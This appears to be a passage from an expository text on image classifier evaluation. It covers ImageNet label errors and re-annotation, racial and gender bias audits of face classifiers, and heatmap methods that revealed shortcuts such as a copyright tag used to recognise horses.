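Volkov and colleagues published the most thorough re-annotation so far in August 2026. They trained seven non-expert annotators, aged 16 to 50. Each annotator worked on one group of related classes at a time, usually about seven classes, which is much easier than remembering 1,000 class names. Before labelling anything, annotators looked through a class's images and wrote a definition based on what the pictures showed, which can differ from what the class name suggests. The class "ear, spike", for example, is supposed to cover spikes of grain, but nearly all its pictures show maize.

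The annotators then drew a box around every object of an ImageNet class that stood out at first sight. The researchers originally planned to have them mark every visible object, but some were only a few dozen pixels wide, and the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The software suggested boxes and displayed 20 likely classes from a CLIP-type model. The researchers periodically gave several annotators the same images, without telling them, to check whether their labels agreed.

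The researchers found that about 12% of images have a wrong recorded label. These include 4,150 images (8.3%) for which a different ImageNet class is valid and 1,886 images (3.8%) that contain no ImageNet class. The researchers also found that 33.3% of images have several valid labels.

The share of images with several labels varies a lot between studies. It is 14.9% in the labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?*, while Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, cite an estimate of 30.0% from a sample of 1,000 images. The same estimate for ImageNetV2 is 34.4%. Anzaku and colleagues argue that this difference explains a substantial part of the 11 to 14 points that classifiers lose on ImageNetV2. The gap narrowed considerably when they compared a classifier's top answers with each image's valid labels, using as many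 answers as there were labels. But if the two sets differed only in their share of images with several labels, the extra 4.4% of images could lower accuracy by at most 4.4 points, so something else must account for most of the drop.

### Why the new labels barely change EVA-02's score

With the new labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy rises from 72.5% to 77.6%, a gain of 5.1 points. EVA-02's goes from 91.33% to 91.38%.

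EVA-02's score is stable because the new labels make many of its wrong answers right and about as many of its right answers wrong. The answers that became wrong had matched a recorded label that the annotators rejected. Kisel and colleagues, from the same research group, reported how many answers were correct under both sets of labels in an earlier round covering 625 classes and 31,250 images, which is enough to calculate each change.

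| Model | Accuracy, recorded labels | Newly right | Newly wrong | Accuracy, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.13% | +5.67 | −5.76 | 90.04% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 85.28% | +6.46 | −5.21 | 86.53% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 84.14% | +7.51 | −4.53 | 87.12% |
| GPT-4o | 76.40% | +9.57 | −3.61 | 82.36% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.74% | +10.81 | −2.87 | 76.68% |

EVA-02's loss of 5.76 points corresponds to 1,800 images. The annotators replaced the recorded label with other classes on 2,972 images, so EVA-02 had given the rejected label on about 61% of them, and GPT-4o on 38%. The figures in the "newly right" column are somewhat inflated because any answer counted as correct on images with no valid class.

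EVA-02 could reproduce a wrong label on an image it had never seen because it learned from training labels that ImageNet's makers had collected in the same way. *Are we done with ImageNet?* gives an example. Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A classifier that picked one of each image's valid labels at random would choose "desktop computer" for 29.9% of the images with that label. Noisy Student, a leading supervised model of 2020, chose it for 71.1%, apparently because it had learned which object ImageNet's makers tended to record.

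EVA-02 might also have been right on some of these images and the annotators wrong. An expert's labels provide a check for a small group of classes. Kisel and colleagues rescored the models on 159 pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert had relabelled. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 84.3% and EVA-02's from 73.6% to 80.5%. GPT-4o gained more here too, so mistakes by non-expert annotators can't fully explain its larger gain.

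The software's suggestions could also have biased the labels in favour of models similar to the software's own. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions may influence annotators. They are now checking the labels in a second phase that uses suggestions from chat models, so the labels could come to favour those models too. Relabelling a few hundred images without suggestions would show how large the effect is.

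### Images the annotators had to judge twice

Kisel and colleagues tested how reliable the corrections were by sending the 2,972 images with replaced labels back to the annotators. For each image, the annotators saw GPT-4o's answer, SigLIP 2's answer, the recorded label and their own team's label, in random order and without knowing where each came from.

On about half of the images, GPT-4o had given a valid class name that disagreed with the team's label. Where the team had given one label, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own for 52.6% of these images, and kept at least part of their own labelling without adding GPT-4o's answer for 30.9%. Where the team had given several labels, the figures were 49.5% and 47.5%.

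The team's correction was completely wrong for 50.6% of the disputed images with one label, which is about 500 images, or 1.6% of everything the team had labelled. The disputed images were unusually hard, so GPT-4o's answers would be less useful on an ordinary sample of corrections. Still, a 1.6% error in the labels is far larger than the differences researchers often report between leading classifiers, and the second pass covered only images whose recorded label the team had already rejected.

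### How the question changes a chat model's score

Besides asking for free answers or providing the full list of 1,000 names, researchers often give chat models multiple-choice questions, usually with four options per image. Kisel and colleagues ran several versions of this test on 625 images, one per class, and measured how often the model chose the recorded label.

| Options shown | GPT-4o | LLaVA-OneVision |
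|---|---|---|
| Recorded label and three random classes | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Recorded label and three classes that EVA-02 confuses with it | 90.7% | 79.9% |
| All 1,000 classes | 74.7% | 42.6% |

The two models look equally good with random alternatives, although they are 32 points apart on the full list. Random alternatives also hide faulty labels. The annotators had rejected the recorded label on 88 of the 625 images, and the researchers had made sure that none of the alternatives was valid. GPT-4o still picked the recorded label almost every time because, like Stock and Cisse's workers, it had no better name to choose from.

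The researchers had replaced the recorded label with a single other class on 36 images. In another test on these images, they offered GPT-4o both labels alongside random alternatives, and it chose the valid one about 52% of the time.

The order of the images also affects measured accuracy. To save money, Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten images per request. The model often gave every image in a batch the same name, so its accuracy on the recorded labels was higher when all ten images shared a recorded label (86.0%) than when the batch was mixed (75.8%). On the new labels the increase was smaller, from 80.8% to 84.6%. The researchers therefore mixed the classes in their main tests.

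### Testing one object at a time

Volkov and colleagues also used the annotators' boxes to test models on individual objects. Besides the 38,628 crops described earlier, they made 96,051 tight crops, one for each box. The tight crops cover an average of 33% of the original image, and the earlier ones cover 82% because the researchers expanded each box as far as possible without including another labelled object.

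| Model | Whole image | Tight crops | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 58.0% | 77.8% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 89.0% | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 4, an open chat model | 75.4% | 59.7% | 65.8% |

EVA-02 falls from first place to last on tight crops. Volkov and colleagues conclude that supervised models lose up to 33 points without the surroundings, whereas chat models lose much less. If so, EVA-02 relies heavily on context and may be using shortcuts.

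The size of the crops complicates this reading. A tight crop of a small object contains few pixels, and enlarging it produces a blurry picture unlike those in ImageNet's training set. Volkov and colleagues suggest that supervised models do badly because their training did not prepare them for small, tightly cropped objects. On expanded crops, EVA-02 loses 13.6 points and Gemma 4 loses 9.6, so the gap between their losses is 4 points, compared with almost 18 on tight crops.

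The expanded crops keep more background and more pixels, and they leave out objects whose boxes overlap, so they can't separate the effect of context from the effect of size. Blurring or replacing the background while keeping the object at its original size would separate the two.

### Label errors in harder test sets

Brittleness researchers often use test sets that have ImageNet's classes but new pictures. One is ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs that its makers chose because a classifier got them wrong. This selection also favours mislabelled pictures, because a classifier that names one correctly is marked wrong.

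Nobody has re-annotated ImageNet-A to the same standard, so Volkov and colleagues estimated its label errors using GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2. The two models gave the same answer on 3,541 of the photographs, and that answer differed from ImageNet-A's label on about 524 of them (14.80%).

Sometimes both models will be wrong in the same way. To estimate how often, the researchers turned to ImageNet's validation images, where they had their own labels. When the two models agreed there on one of ImageNet-A's classes, their answer was wrong 2.57% of the time. Subtracting this from the ImageNet-A figure gives

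(14.80% − 2.57%) × 3,541 = 12.23% × 3,541 ≈ 433

or 5.8% of the whole set. If that is right, a classifier that never made a mistake would score at most about 94% on ImageNet-A. Volkov and colleagues call 433 a lower bound, since the calculation ignores label errors on the other 3,959 photographs.

The estimate assumes that the models make the same mistake no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet pictures. This is doubtful because the ImageNet-A images were picked to fool a classifier. The models agree on only 47% of ImageNet-A, compared with 68% of ImageNetV2, so at least one of them is wrong more often on ImageNet-A. If each model's error rate doubled and their errors were independent, both would be wrong four times as often. If the shared error rate among the images they agree on were four times as high, the estimate would fall from 433 label errors to (14.80% − 10.28%) × 3,541,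 or 160.

Volkov and colleagues chose these two models because they consider the models' errors uncorrelated. They cite Kisel and colleagues, who found the errors of chat models only weakly correlated with those of other models. The two models also probably share a component, since the researchers matched GPT-4o's written answers to class names with SigLIP 2's text encoder and say that they kept their earlier choices. The 2.57% already includes any correlation on ordinary images, so a weak correlation is a problem only if it is stronger on difficult images.

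The same method gives estimates for other test sets. ObjectNet contains photos of household objects in unusual poses and places, and CounterAnimal contains photos of animals in different surroundings. Each estimate would fall to zero if shared mistakes were more common than on ImageNet by the factor in the last column.

| Test set | Images on which the models agree | Answer differs from label | Expected shared mistakes | Estimated label errors | Falls to zero at |
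|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 | 5.8 times |
| CounterAnimal | 10,444 | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 | 2.4 times |
| ImageNetV2 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 | 2.4 times |
| ObjectNet | 11,916 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 | 1.7 times |

ImageNet-A's estimate can tolerate the largest departure from the assumption, even though its images make the assumption least plausible. ObjectNet's estimate is the most fragile, because all 436 supposed label errors could be mistakes by the models if unusual poses made shared mistakes 1.7 times as common. The assumption is easiest to defend for ImageNetV2, because its pictures were collected in nearly the same way as the originals.

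The two percentages in the formula also use different standards. On ImageNet, the researchers accepted any valid label, but the other sets usually have only one label per image. If a photograph labeled "beetle" also shows a leaf, and the models' predictions agree on "leaf", the method counts a label error even though the label is correct. Some of the 433 cases may therefore be incomplete labels rather than wrong ones.

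People could settle most of this question by looking at the roughly 524 ImageNet-A photographs on which the two models agree with each other but not with the label. At Ng's pace of a minute per image, this would take one person about nine hours.

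## Comparing images of people to find racial and gender bias

Even with corrected labels, an aggregate error rate can hide the fact that a classifier works well on pictures of white men and badly on pictures of Black women, or that it uses skin colour as a spurious cue. Researchers look for these faults by comparing images that differ in who appears in them.

### Prototypes and criticisms

Besides their crowd study of errors, Stock and Cisse looked for bias in images that ResNet-101 classified correctly. They sorted the images of a class by how easily tiny changes to the pixels could change the classifier's answer. They made these changes in adversarial steps, each of which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the right answer less likely:

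x_new = x + ε × sign(∇ℓ)

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, ε is the small step size, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the loss changes with each pixel's value, and its sign determines whether that value goes up or down.

Stock and Cisse called an image a prototype if ResNet-101 still classified it correctly after ten steps, because it closely matched what the classifier had learned about the class. They called an image a criticism if the answer changed after one step, because it fitted the class poorly.

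They then tested whether such images help people understand a class. In each round, a crowd worker saw six classes, each represented by six images, and assigned a new image to one of the classes. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The researchers kept about 1,600 answers across seven ways of choosing the images. Workers were right 57.06% of the time when each class was represented by three prototypes and three criticisms, compared with 49.80% when it was represented by random images.

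| How the researchers chose the images | Prototypes and criticisms | Prototypes only |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial steps | 57.06% | 55.02% |
| MMD-critic, an earlier statistical method | 50.64% | 53.18% |
| The classifier's confidence | 49.36% | 52.44% |

Each score is uncertain by about 3.2 points. If adversarial selection were no better than random selection, a gap of 7.3 points would turn up about one time in nine. In Stock and Cisse's results, adding criticisms raised the score with the adversarial method but lowered it with the other two, although they state that it always helps.

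### The basketball case

Stock and Cisse applied the method to ImageNet's "basketball" class, whose pictures often show people. Some pictures show both Black and white people, so the shares below can add up to more than 100%.

| Basketball images | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | about 55% |
| Prototypes | about 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

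Black and white people appear about equally often in the training images, yet most prototypes show a Black person and nearly all criticisms show a white person. Stock and Cisse concluded that the classifier had learned a biased representation of the class. They do not say how many prototypes and criticisms they inspected. The examples they print are test images, and ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the percentages may come from a few dozen pictures.

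"ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy" (Stock and Cisse, 2018) used pairs of similar photographs from the web whose main visible difference was the people's skin colour. ResNet-101 classified every picture with a Black person as "basketball" and gave a different label to the similar pictures of other people.

This is suggestive, but the researchers used only a few pairs, picked them by eye, and did not control for clothing, pose or setting. They also do not report how many pairs they tried. In a separate test, they ranked the regions of a basketball picture by importance to the classifier, and the top region included the writing on the player's jersey. If the pictures of Black players more often showed professional games, the classifier could have been responding to the uniforms and the arena rather than the players' race.

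Stock and Cisse did not establish the cause, but they suggested that Black people might be more common in basketball pictures than in ImageNet's other classes. A classifier could then treat their presence as evidence of basketball, even though the basketball class is balanced. Suppose Black people appeared in 53% of basketball pictures and 5% of all others, and white people in 55% and 30%. Seeing a Black person would then multiply the odds of "basketball" by 10.6, and seeing a white person by only 1.8. The 5% and 30% are invented, but counting the pictures that show Black and white people in a sample of ImageNet's training set would give real figures.

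The researchers report similar faults in ResNet-101, which often labeled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball" and street lamps against a blue sky as "traffic light". They give no counts for either, and the red clothes could have influenced the "ping-pong ball" label as much as the people's race.

### Gender Shades

A balanced test set measures how often a classifier fails on each group, which a few pairs of images can't do. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) built such a set to test commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Two existing test sets were of little use for this because 79.6% of the people in one, IJB-A, and 86.2% in the other, Adience, had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A.

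Buolamwini and Gebru's own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contains official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because women hold a large share of the seats and because skin tones differ widely between the African and European countries. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They determined gender from names, titles such as "Ms", and appearance, and they acknowledge that two gender categories do not cover everyone.

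In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The table shows the share of each group that each classifier misclassified.

| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
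| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker women made up 21.3% of the set but more than 60% of each classifier's errors. A less balanced set would have hidden much of this. With IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's overall error rate would be

0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% = 2.2%

instead of 6.3%, even though the classifier would still be wrong about one darker woman in five.

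Reporting error rates separately by skin type and by gender would also be misleading. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker faces and 4.7% of lighter ones, but this gap comes entirely from the women. It did as well on darker men as on lighter men, so the skin type figures alone would wrongly suggest a general weakness on darker skin.

Portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper than those from the African ones, which could have produced the gap in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were more uniform and the members had the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else. South Africa contributed only about 27 lighter women, so a perfect score on them is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%. The other two classifiers also did far worse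 on darker women than on anyone else, so image quality probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Buolamwini and Gebru noted that darker skin might correlate with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the classifiers' training images, and they did not claim that skin tone itself caused the errors.

### The follow-up audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) measured the same three companies' classifiers again in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates on darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The 30.4-point drop left one company with an error rate of about 4% on darker women. That company must be IBM or Face++, because Microsoft's rate had started at 20.8%.

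Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's classifier was wrong on 8.7% of all faces and 31.4% of darker-skinned women's faces. Kairos's was wrong on 6.6% and 22.5%.

The contrast suggests that public criticism led the three named companies to improve. It is not conclusive, because Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier measurements for Amazon and Kairos, and the named companies might have updated their products anyway. Raji and Buolamwini also reused the portraits from the first audit, which Buolamwini and Gebru had made available for download. A company could have adjusted its classifier to these portraits, so a new set of faces would be a better test of whether the improvement was general.

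### Synthetic faces and the effect of hair

A classifier's error rate can differ between groups even when the classifier ignores the trait that defines the groups. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 30% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. If 80% of the darker-skinned women in a test set have short hair, but only 10% of the lighter-skinned women do, the classifier will be wrong on 25% of the darker-skinned women and 7.5% of the lighter-skinned women.

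Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) raise this concern in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. In the parliamentary portraits used by Gender Shades, almost none of the lighter-skinned women have short hair, and very few of the men have long hair. To separate the traits, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated faces in which they could vary one trait at a time.

The researchers used StyleGAN2, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. Crowd workers rated 5,000 of its faces for traits such as age, skin tone and hair length, and the researchers used these ratings to learn how to change the numbers to alter each trait. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers corrected this by making each trait's direction of change perpendicular to those of the other traits.

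The researchers generated eight versions of a face from each of 1,000 starting points, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Crowd workers rated these faces too, because the generator didn't always produce what the researchers intended. The gender the raters perceived counted as the right answer. After the researchers removed images of children, unclear cases and faces that looked fake, 5,335 images remained.

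They trained two networks on public collections of face photographs and tested them on both image sets. On the parliamentary portraits, both networks did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial classifiers had. On the synthetic faces, the networks made more errors on women than on men and more on short-haired women than on long-haired ones, but their errors did not differ consistently between skin tones.

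To estimate the effect of each trait separately, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_j × x_j

where p is the probability of an error and x_j is 1 if the face has trait j and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β_j is the change in the log odds of an error when trait j is present and all the others stay the same. Gender, age, hair length, facial hair and makeup all had significant effects, and the effect of skin tone was negligible.

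The coefficients can be misleading if the researchers left out a trait that matters, and they found that earrings were one such trait. The generator tended to add earrings when it turned a darker-skinned man into a darker-skinned woman, but nobody had rated the images for earrings. A classifier that uses earrings to identify women would then make fewer errors on darker-skinned women, which could hide a real effect of skin tone. The generator also often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may be why longer hair did not cause more errors on men.

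All four researchers worked with Amazon Web Services, and Amazon's classifier had failed on 31.4% of darker-skinned women in the follow-up audit. They did not test Amazon's classifier or any other commercial one, arguing that companies can change their products at any time, so other researchers could not repeat the test. Their result therefore applies only to two research networks and does not show that commercial systems are free of bias.

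Another study supports their conclusion about skin tone but not the one about hair. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) investigated the gap that Gender Shades had found. It concluded that skin type had a minimal effect, according to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020). When the researchers removed the hair from the images, classifiers remained accurate overall and still did worse on some groups than on others, which suggests that hair isn't the main cause either. The two studies that disagree about hair used different classifiers and images, so each finding could be correct for the ones tested.

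*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extended the synthetic method to programs that decide whether two pictures show the same person. Synthetic faces have no real identity to check the programs' answers against, so human annotators judged whether the faces in each of 48,000 pairs looked like the same person.

### FHIBE

The parliamentary portraits have few labels beyond gender and skin type, which limits how far researchers can investigate a gap. In November 2025, Sony AI published a more detailed set of real photographs, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in *Nature*. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes a set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people, all of whom consented to its use. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone and hairstyle. Each image also comes with information about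 the camera, lighting, weather and scene, and annotators recorded head position and distance from the camera.

With these labels, a developer can first compare error rates across groups, for example by pronoun and ancestry together. If the model does badly on a group, the developer can then check whether the errors are concentrated in images with a certain hairstyle, pose or background. Alice Xiang, who led the project, explains in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that this second check can reveal learned associations that contribute to the biased results.

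Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) reports that some models misgendered people because of their hairstyles, which fits the result from the synthetic faces. Other models associated African ancestry with rural surroundings. The project team also found that face detection and matching models tended to do better on younger and lighter-skinned people, although Springer Nature Communities' *FHIBE* notes that this varied by model and task.

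FHIBE doesn't rule out hidden causes, because the researchers did not control who had which hairstyle or where they stood, and a developer can account for a trait only if the dataset records it. The groups are also small. The team aimed for about equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, which would be about 40 people per group. Dividing each group by five hairstyles would leave about eight people per cell, and fewer in some because the set has too few older people, as Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge.

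The FHIBE project team tested different kinds of programs from those in Gender Shades, so its results do not update the Gender Shades error rates. More recently, *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured gender bias in eight open vision-language models and found the largest effect in InternVL3.5, a model from 2025.

### Choosing a comparison

The three kinds of comparison suit different purposes.

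| Comparison | What it can establish | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar photographs | That a suspected cue deserves a proper test | The choice of pairs, and differences in clothing or setting |
| A balanced set of real photographs | How often a classifier fails on each group in the set | Traits that are more common in one group than in another |
| Synthetic faces that differ in chosen traits | Whether a trait affects the classifier's answers | Unintended changes, such as added earrings |

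Someone deciding whether to use a gender classifier needs its error rates on real photographs. If it misclassifies a darker-skinned woman because of her short hair, she is no better off than if the cause were her skin tone, and if short hair is common in her group, the classifier will misclassify the group more often.

To repair the classifier, developers need to know what causes its errors. After the parliamentary results, the obvious repair would be to add more pictures of darker-skinned women to the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead recommend adding pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as more children and teenagers. Developers could compare the two repairs by training one network with each set of added pictures and testing both networks on new photographs.

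Knowing the effect of each trait also helps predict error rates for people unlike those in the test set, which isn't possible from parliamentary portraits alone. In a town where only 30% of the women have short hair, the classifier in the hair example would be wrong on 12.5% of all the women.

The basketball case still needs a controlled test. Researchers could change the players' skin tone in many photographs, leave the jerseys, ball and setting unchanged, and count how often the classifier's answer changes.

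## Heatmaps and the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

Stock and Cisse could not tell whether ResNet-101 was reacting to the basketball players' skin colour or to their jerseys. Heatmaps can help answer such questions by marking the parts of an image that most affected the classifier's output. They showed that one horse classifier relied on a copyright tag.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the edges and textures in each area of a picture and passes the summary to a simple classifier. The scores below are average precision, which is 100% when a classifier ranks every picture of a class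 above every picture without it.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Cat | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Cow | 47.6% | 61.1% |
| Dog | 42.3% | 76.2% |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The Fisher vector classifier was far behind on the other four-legged animals but almost level on horses. In hindsight that looks suspicious, but people rarely investigate a good score.

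On a typical horse photograph, the neural network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The researchers then checked the dataset and found such tags on about 20% of the horse photographs, all from the same horse-themed website. People had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

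Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was picking up on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

### Why reading the errors would miss the tag

When the classifier identified a horse photograph by its copyright tag, the answer was correct, so the photograph was not counted as an error. The test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs and had the tag about as often, so the shortcut worked on both.

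The missed horses are a faint clue, because few of them would have a tag. If tags made no difference, the probability that none of 20 missed horses had one would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. But an engineer looking at them could easily overlook the missing tags, because tags have nothing to do with horses and most horse photographs don't have one anyway.

### Removing the tag and adding it to a car

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the copyright tag out of a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the classifier labelled it a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network's output.

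The researchers made these edits to individual pictures, but they also compared how well each classifier recognized the tagged and untagged horse photographs in the test set. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the neural network did about equally well on both.

The tag can't explain the classifier's whole score, because four fifths of the horse photographs don't have it. Many of those come from riding competitions, and the classifier used the hurdles as another cue. It relied on similar cues for other classes: it recognised boats mainly by the water below them, for example, and labelled a shipwreck on land an "aeroplane".

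Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why the neural network did not rely on the tag. The Fisher vector method summarises areas of the picture separately, which makes it easy to learn a cue that always appears in the same place. The network had also been trained on ImageNet, which has many more pictures of animals, before it was trained on PASCAL photographs. Training the same network on PASCAL photographs alone would help to distinguish between these explanations.

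### How a heatmap is computed

The researchers made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer below and passes on a result. LRP first runs the image through the network in the usual way to get a score for "horse". It then works backwards, dividing that score among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The rule for each step is

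R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

where R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is the contribution that unit i in the layer below made to it. The sum over k covers all the units that feed unit j.

If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two units below, those units get relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. If a unit feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from each. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score. Colouring each pixel by its relevance produces the heatmap.

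LRP measures how much a pixel contributed to the score, whereas a gradient measures how the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Versions of LRP differ in how they treat negative contributions. For the Fisher vector classifier, the researchers had to spread relevance evenly over patches of pixels, so its heatmaps are coarser than the network's.

Because relevance can be added up, the researchers could also measure how much a classifier relied on an object's surroundings:

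μ = (mean relevance per pixel outside the object's box) / (mean relevance per pixel inside it)

The ratio, calculated using only pixels with positive relevance, was much lower for the neural network than for the Fisher vector classifier on most classes. Indoor objects such as chairs and sofas were exceptions, probably because they often appear in the same photographs.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

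Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, and the tag was on only one horse photograph in five. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps of a class so that a person needs to look at only a few groups. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph of the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 values.
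3. Link each heatmap to the few others that are most similar to it.
4. Look for groups with many links inside them and few links between them.
5. Show a person examples from each group.

The fourth step uses a matrix L = D − W, where W records which heatmaps are linked and D records how many links each heatmap has. The eigenvalues of L indicate how many groups the heatmaps form. If there are four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the number of eigenvalues close to zero before a jump indicates the number of groups.

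SpRAy found four groups in the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps. One highlighted horses and riders, one highlighted hurdles, and two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The neural network's heatmaps formed a single group. Sorting the photographs themselves by similarity did not isolate the tag, because the photographs grouped by colour and composition.

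The researchers already knew about the tag from looking at heatmaps, so this result mainly confirmed that SpRAy could find it. The neural network's "aeroplane" class was a better test, because the researchers had missed a problem there when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. SpRAy picked out a group of aeroplane heatmaps that were brightest along the top and bottom edges of the image. The network required square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels, which for aeroplanes often produced strips of plain blue. The network had learned to use these strips to identify aeroplanes.

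To check, they made the photographs square in other ways, such as cropping them, mirroring their edges or filling the extra space with random noise. Each alternative lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", and noise lowered it most. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes, so this was a weaker shortcut than the horse tag.

Shrinking the heatmaps to a grid works best for cues that stay in roughly the same place. Anders, Weber and colleagues later compared heatmaps in a way that allows for differences in position, size and rotation. They analysed artefacts in ImageNet, the Adience face photographs and a collection of skin lesion images, and proposed removing a cue's influence by training the network further or adding layers to it.

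### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested whether heatmaps help people notice a shortcut. Their method, LIME, needs only a classifier's answers and not its inner workings. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then gives each patch a weight, choosing the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

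Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the probability the classifier assigns to the class for copy z, and g(z) is LIME's estimate of that probability, based on the weights of the visible patches. π(z) is larger for copies that are more like the original. LIME gives a weight to only a limited number of patches, for example ten, and displays those that raise the estimate.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise.

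The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no heatmaps. The classifier was right on eight, but it called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's heatmaps and answered again. Three evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

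| | Before heatmaps | After heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students mentioned snow only after seeing the heatmaps. Some of them might have thought of it anyway on a second look, and the study can't rule this out because it had no comparison group that answered twice without heatmaps. The two errors were also strong hints, and 12 students had already worked out the pattern from them.

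The larger limitation is that Ribeiro and colleagues chose the flaw themselves. Snow is easy to see, covers a large part of the picture, and was the classifier's main cue. The experiment shows that trained people can recognise such a flaw when a heatmap highlights it, but it provides little evidence about whether they would recognise flaws that nobody planted, which may be less obvious.

### Planted cues that heatmaps did not reveal

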